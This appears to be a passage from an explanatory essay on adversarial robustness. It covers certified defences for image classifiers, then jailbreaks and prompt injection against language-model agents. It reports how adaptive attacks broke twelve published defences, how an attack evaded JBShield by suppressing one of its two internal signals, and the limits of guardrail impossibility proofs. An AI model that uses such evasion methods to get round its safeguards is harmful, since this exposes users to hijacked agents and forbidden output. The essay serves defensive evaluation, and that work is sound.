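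For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is

$$r = 0.25 \times (2.326 + 2.326) \approx 1.16.$$

If the attacker moves the image by 1.0, A still has a probability of at least 63% and B at most 37%. At 1.16 both limits reach 50%, so the guarantee ends.

A later attack cannot overturn a correct certificate, because the proof covers every perturbation within the radius, including those that no existing attack can find. The proof also does not rely on any assumption about the network's gradients or the cause of adversarial examples. An error in the proof or the code could still make a certificate wrong.

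In practice the defender estimates the probabilities from a sample, which leaves a small, chosen risk of error. Suppose all 1,000 noisy copies receive label A. Then p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.23 if B has all the remaining probability. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius grows to 1.91. Larger guarantees therefore require far more computation for each image.

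A certified ℓ2 radius of 1.16 covers all ℓ∞ changes to a CIFAR-10 image only up to 1.16/√3,072, or about 5.4/255, which is less than the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the stable label is correct, so a smoothed classifier that labels a dog "cat" can certify that wrong label.

An attacker can move an image beyond its certified radius, and the altered image may then receive the wrong label with a large certificate of its own. Two certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, so if both have a radius of 1.16, their centres must be at least 2.33 apart. But a user who sees only the altered image cannot tell that it has been altered, so a large certificate is not evidence that the input is the original.

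Other certified defences directly guarantee robustness to ℓ∞ changes. One network on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and its measured accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures, so future attacks can lower the measured result by at most 0.4 points. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The best adversarially trained network has more than twice the measured robustness, but no proof limits how far a better attack could reduce it.

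### Do small perturbations matter to real attackers?

Both kinds of defence are usually designed to resist small changes, as measured by a stated norm. Gilmer and colleagues object that few real attacks take this form. They looked for a product or service where an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case.

Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. A spammer designs an image from scratch. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or add a border, because viewers who want to see the match will tolerate obvious changes. Distance in a norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually produces a large change in every norm.

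They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier makes a mistake. This takes about 16 attempts on average against the best robust CIFAR-10 network, which gets 6.32% of these images wrong, and about 200 against the best ordinary classifier, which gets 0.5% wrong. A defence that hinders attackers who alter images can therefore make this attack easier.

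Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with part of this argument. He points out that security also depends on how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. An error that FGSM finds in one step may be more useful to an attacker than many errors scattered among ordinary images.

Carlini and colleagues give the usual reply, that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. This holds if the real attacker can also make the small change, as anyone who uploads an image file can. The argument is weaker when the attacker can only put stickers on a road sign, because the camera may not record tiny changes reliably. The reply therefore supports using small-norm tests to reject defences, but passing one is not enough reason to rely on a defence.

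The simple problem is also scientifically useful because, with a fixed limit on perturbation size, researchers can compare defences and show that a claim is false. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Position* that robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They argue that if researchers cannot make progress on such well-defined problems, there is little hope for broader and vaguer ones.

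Since 2018, a use has also emerged in which invisibility itself helps the attacker. Zhang and colleagues, who fooled commercial systems with plain PGD, point to people who ask an AI system to check an image they can also see. An obvious change would warn these people, but an invisible one gives them no sign that the system is responding to something other than what they see.

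## Applying the same steps to defences of language models

Most defences of language models, the systems behind chatbots, are meant to stop one of two attacks. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden, such as explain how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in a web page, an email or other material that the model reads while working for the user, and the model follows them. Prompt injection is most dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning that it can act through tools, because a hijacked agent can send private files to a stranger or make a payment.

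A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing to answer. But an agent that stops whenever it encounters a prompt injection leaves the user's task unfinished. To finish it, the agent has to ignore the injected instructions and still use the material around them.

### What changes when the input is text

There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts, so there is no perturbation budget. Adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. An attacker has no reason to stay close to any original text, so a threat model has to state other limits, such as which text the attacker can write, how many attempts they get and what they know about the defence. Tramèr's conversion of a detector into a classifier needs a distance, so it cannot be used here.

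Success is also harder to measure for jailbreaks than for attacks on image classifiers. An evaluator can compare a classifier's answer with the correct label, but somebody has to judge whether a language model's answer is harmful, and evaluators often leave this to another model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, warn that attacks can fool these judges as well, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. Prompt injection is easier to score, because a program can check whether the agent carried out the injected task.

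Text also consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), so an attacker cannot take a small step along a gradient. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, typically needs 256,000 queries to optimise 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable. A failed gradient attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness here than for images, whether or not the defence masks its gradients. Skilled people still regularly outperform automated attacks on language models, whereas simple programs are far better than people at finding adversarial images.

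### The premises and how they could be false

Filters block text that looks dangerous before it reaches the model or the user. Their premise is that attacks look unusual, which is false if an attack reads like ordinary office correspondence. Identically worded requests to forward a document may be legitimate in one email and an attack in another, so a filter that checks only the email cannot distinguish them.

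Filters on the model's answers face a further problem. The claim that a filter stops all forbidden information implies that it can recognise this information in every code the recipient can decode. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) cites a proof by Glukhov and colleagues that censorship fails when the recipient can decode encoded answers, even if the length of the answers is limited.

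Other defences train the model on known attacks, on the premise that future attacks will resemble them. This premise failed for images when multi-step attacks fooled networks trained on single-step FGSM examples. Attackers have even more room to devise new attacks in language, since they can change the whole approach and not just the wording.

Methods based on internal representations examine or alter the model's activations while it processes a prompt. They assume that harmful output, or an attempt to obtain it, produces a recognisable pattern in those activations. But the pattern may appear only in the attacks the designers studied, as high local intrinsic dimensionality did with images.

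Some designers add instructions that remind the model what the user wants. They assume that injections work by distracting the model, which is false if the injected task appears to be part of the user's request. Others run a hidden test alongside the real task and assume that any injection will also disturb the test, but an injection that affects only the real task would go unnoticed.

### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

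Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, tested twelve defences chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. They used gradient attacks, a search in which a language model proposes changes to earlier attempts, and reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write better attacks from feedback. They also held a public competition with over 500 participants. The table shows the highest success rates they reported for the automated attacks.

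| Defence | What it does | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimised against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful internal representations | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | Every case tested |
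| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and looks for the same actions | 95% |

The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's figure was 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, and Data Sentinel's designers reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues themselves measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching using AgentDojo's ready-made attacks. These figures were accurate for the attacks tested, which did not adapt to the defence.

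Hiding a defence's test from attackers provides little protection, as MELON shows. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew its design. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the designers should have assumed from the start that attackers would know the design.

The human testers found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Against the filters, they found 123 even in the strictest setting. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. This compares one program with hundreds of people, so it does not show that a typical person is better than the search. The comparison is still relevant to a public service, which may also face hundreds of attackers.

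The percentages are not a ranking of the twelve defences, because the tests differed. The search also received each filter's confidence score, which a real service might hide. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether an attack could break each defence at all. They did not study how much harder each defence made the attack.

### A defence that reads internal signals

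JBShield, a later defence, looks for two internal signals, one for harmful subject matter and one for an attempted jailbreak. It rejects a prompt only if both signals exceed their thresholds. Its designers reported that no GCG attack succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B, a small publicly available model.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, noticed that an attacker needs to suppress only one of the two signals. If both thresholds are 0.5, for example, JBShield rejects a prompt with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 but accepts one with scores of 0.4 and 0.9. They changed GCG's objective to keep the signal for harmful subject matter low. Their attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings, and 53.4% in the best one. Recalibrating JBShield with more examples did not stop it. The model could produce harmful output without the full signature, so the premise failed.

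JBShield also finds the jailbreak signal separately for each family of attacks. Derya and Sunar point out that this assumes the defender knows which kind of attack is coming. A reader could have questioned that assumption before running any attack.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement. In many models, refusals depend on one direction in activation space, and GCG works by suppressing it. The new defence measures how strongly a prompt activates this direction at several layers and token positions, which gives 15 numbers. It rejects the prompt if the combination is unlike those of ordinary harmless and harmful prompts. Suppressing refusal tends to make the 15 numbers abnormal, so it conflicts with the attacker's other aim of getting past the defence.

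Against an attacker who knew the weights and the defence, the highest success rate was 7%, with 13 times as much computation. The designers deserve credit for attacking their own work, but 7% is only the success rate of the best attack they found, which came from the GCG family. The argument about conflicting aims is less convincing for a jailbreak that uses persuasion and doesn't suppress refusal in the way GCG does, and human testers often find attacks of a different kind.

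### When more training attacks do not help

Developers often use automated tools to find successful injections and then train their agents to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

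The researchers trained agents on each collection and tested them on 40 other tasks with three new attacks. The two training methods were imitation of correct behaviour and reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one. The table gives the number of tasks on which the most successful attack hijacked the agent.

| Model | Training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
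|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B | Reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B | Imitation | 6 | 8 |

In three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. However, the two collections for Llama-8B were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections), and their results differed by only one or two tasks. The claim that a larger collection can do worse therefore rests mainly on the first row. If the two results in that row were independent, chance would produce a gap of at least eight tasks about 8% of the time. The 40 tasks were also unusually vulnerable because, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen3-4B.

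The experiment better supports the weaker claim that the number of successful attacks in a training set is a poor guide to the resulting robustness. He and colleagues suggest this is because the tools keep reusing a few strategies. Both tools encourage variety, but rewording an attack can be enough to satisfy their measures of it. RL-Hammer's designers had reported that it met its variety target by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

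Another possible reason is that the tools attacked only the original model, whereas adversarial training for images attacks the current weights at every step. Nasr and colleagues draw the same contrast when they discuss the failures of StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers.

PIPETTE, the system built by He and colleagues, rewards the attack tool for successful injections that use a new strategy. Injections succeeded against agents trained this way on at most 10% of the 40 tasks, even when automated attackers could make about 250 attempts per task. PIPETTE also collects its attacks against the original model, so if this result holds up, varied attacks can make up for at least some of the weakness of using a fixed collection. But the evidence so far comes from its designers' tests, which used automated attackers.

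A low hijacking rate can also mean that the agent does very little. Llama-8B completed 40.21% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training, but only about 16% after training by imitation. By contrast, the Qwen3-4B agent that PIPETTE trained completed 64.95%, up from 61.86% before training. Anyone judging a defence for agents therefore needs to know how often attacks succeed, and how often the agent completes the user's task both with and without an attack.

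### A proof about every set of guardrails

Guardrails are the rules, filters and other controls that keep a model within its developer's policy. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) offers a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. Vassilev's employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presented the result as showing that there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules.

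The proof first assumes that prompts can have any length and that computation is unlimited. It treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. It then adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem due to Gregory Chaitin:

1. Take the prompts x that the policy blocks. There are infinitely many, because adding harmless words to a blocked prompt gives another one.
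2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". It must be true for some blocked prompts, since there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer.
3. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all proofs until the checker verifies this statement for some x, and then outputs that x.
4. This program needs only about c + log₂ n bits, where c is a constant. If c is 10,000 and n is 20,000, its length is about 10,015 bits.
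5. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,015 bits would output an x that supposedly requires more than 20,000. That is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, although it is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.

Vassilev's proof shows that the checker cannot verify certain truths about the lengths of programs. But a guardrail only has to block or allow a prompt, which does not require finding the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The proof also covers only prompts that the policy already blocks. Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts evade every policy therefore does not follow.

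A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a counterexample that shows the gap. The five steps apply to it too, and it still cannot verify some truths about program lengths, but no adversarial prompt gets through it.

Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a table could in principle list the right decision for each one. Nobody could build such a table, because with 100,000 different tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. This is a very serious practical obstacle to complete testing, but it does not prove that every guardrail must fail.

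Direct published criticism of this proof is hard to find, but several other papers state more carefully what such theorems can establish. A guardrail that blocks everything is useless, so a meaningful theorem must also require the guardrail to allow acceptable behaviour. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers guardrails that decide whether to run a program. It argues that no algorithm can block every program with a given kind of dangerous behaviour and allow all the others. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* reaches a similar result for a model that can output any text. If no algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy permits it, then any filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

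Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted. A gatekeeper can't certify it today but can refuse to run it. Pérez-Acle states that the paper's theorem does not show that deployed agents fail. Such hard cases were rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, and they are unavoidable only when somebody writes programs to defeat the gatekeeper.

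These theorems rule out a vendor's claim that a fixed set of guardrails enforces any policy perfectly, with no missed violations and no unnecessary refusals. Like the theorems about image classifiers, they don't show whether a particular defence works, how often an attack on it would succeed or how long the attack would take. The evidence against the twelve defences came from attacks.

### Raising the attacker's cost

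Many defenders accept that they cannot stop every attack. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the best defenders can hope for may be to reduce the likelihood or impact of prompt injection attacks, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks and updating their guardrails until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". This aim is reasonable whether or not his proof holds.

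Current attacks give some support to this approach. Google found 32% more malicious injections on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). But neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which ran its own search, found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. A filter that stops only crude attacks can therefore still be useful, as Nasr and colleagues concede.

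But a claim about how much effort an attack takes needs evidence about effort, and a low success rate for old attacks does not provide it. An evaluator should measure the effort per success with and without the defence, using the best known attack in each case. Derya and Sunar's figures show how to begin. If one attempt against JBShield takes one unit of effort, and the factor of 13 is relative to this, then a hundred attempts against JBShield take 100 units and produce about 46 successes, or 2.2 units per success. A hundred attempts against the new defence take 1,300 units and produce 7 successes, or 186 units per success. Each success then takes about 86 times as much effort against the new defence, at least until somebody finds a better attack.

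Whether that is enough depends on the actual price of a unit. At one dollar a unit, $186 may deter a prankster but not a thief who expects to steal thousands. The cost per victim also falls if the attacker can reuse a successful prompt, and GCG attacks made on one model often work on others. Frequent updates help only if they block more than the exact wording the defender has found, and a tool that finds the same strategy thousands of times gives little reason to expect that they will.

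Benchmark scores are no substitute for such measurements. BIML (2026), a research institute for machine-learning security, argues that people can use the scores to compare models on specific tasks but should never treat them as security ratings.

Defenders can also limit the damage without recognising an attack. An agent that can only summarise web pages cannot make a payment, whatever instructions an attacker injects. An evaluator can check this claim by examining which actions the surrounding software allows, without relying on any premise about what attacks look like. The protection covers only the actions that the software blocks, so the agent could still produce a false summary.
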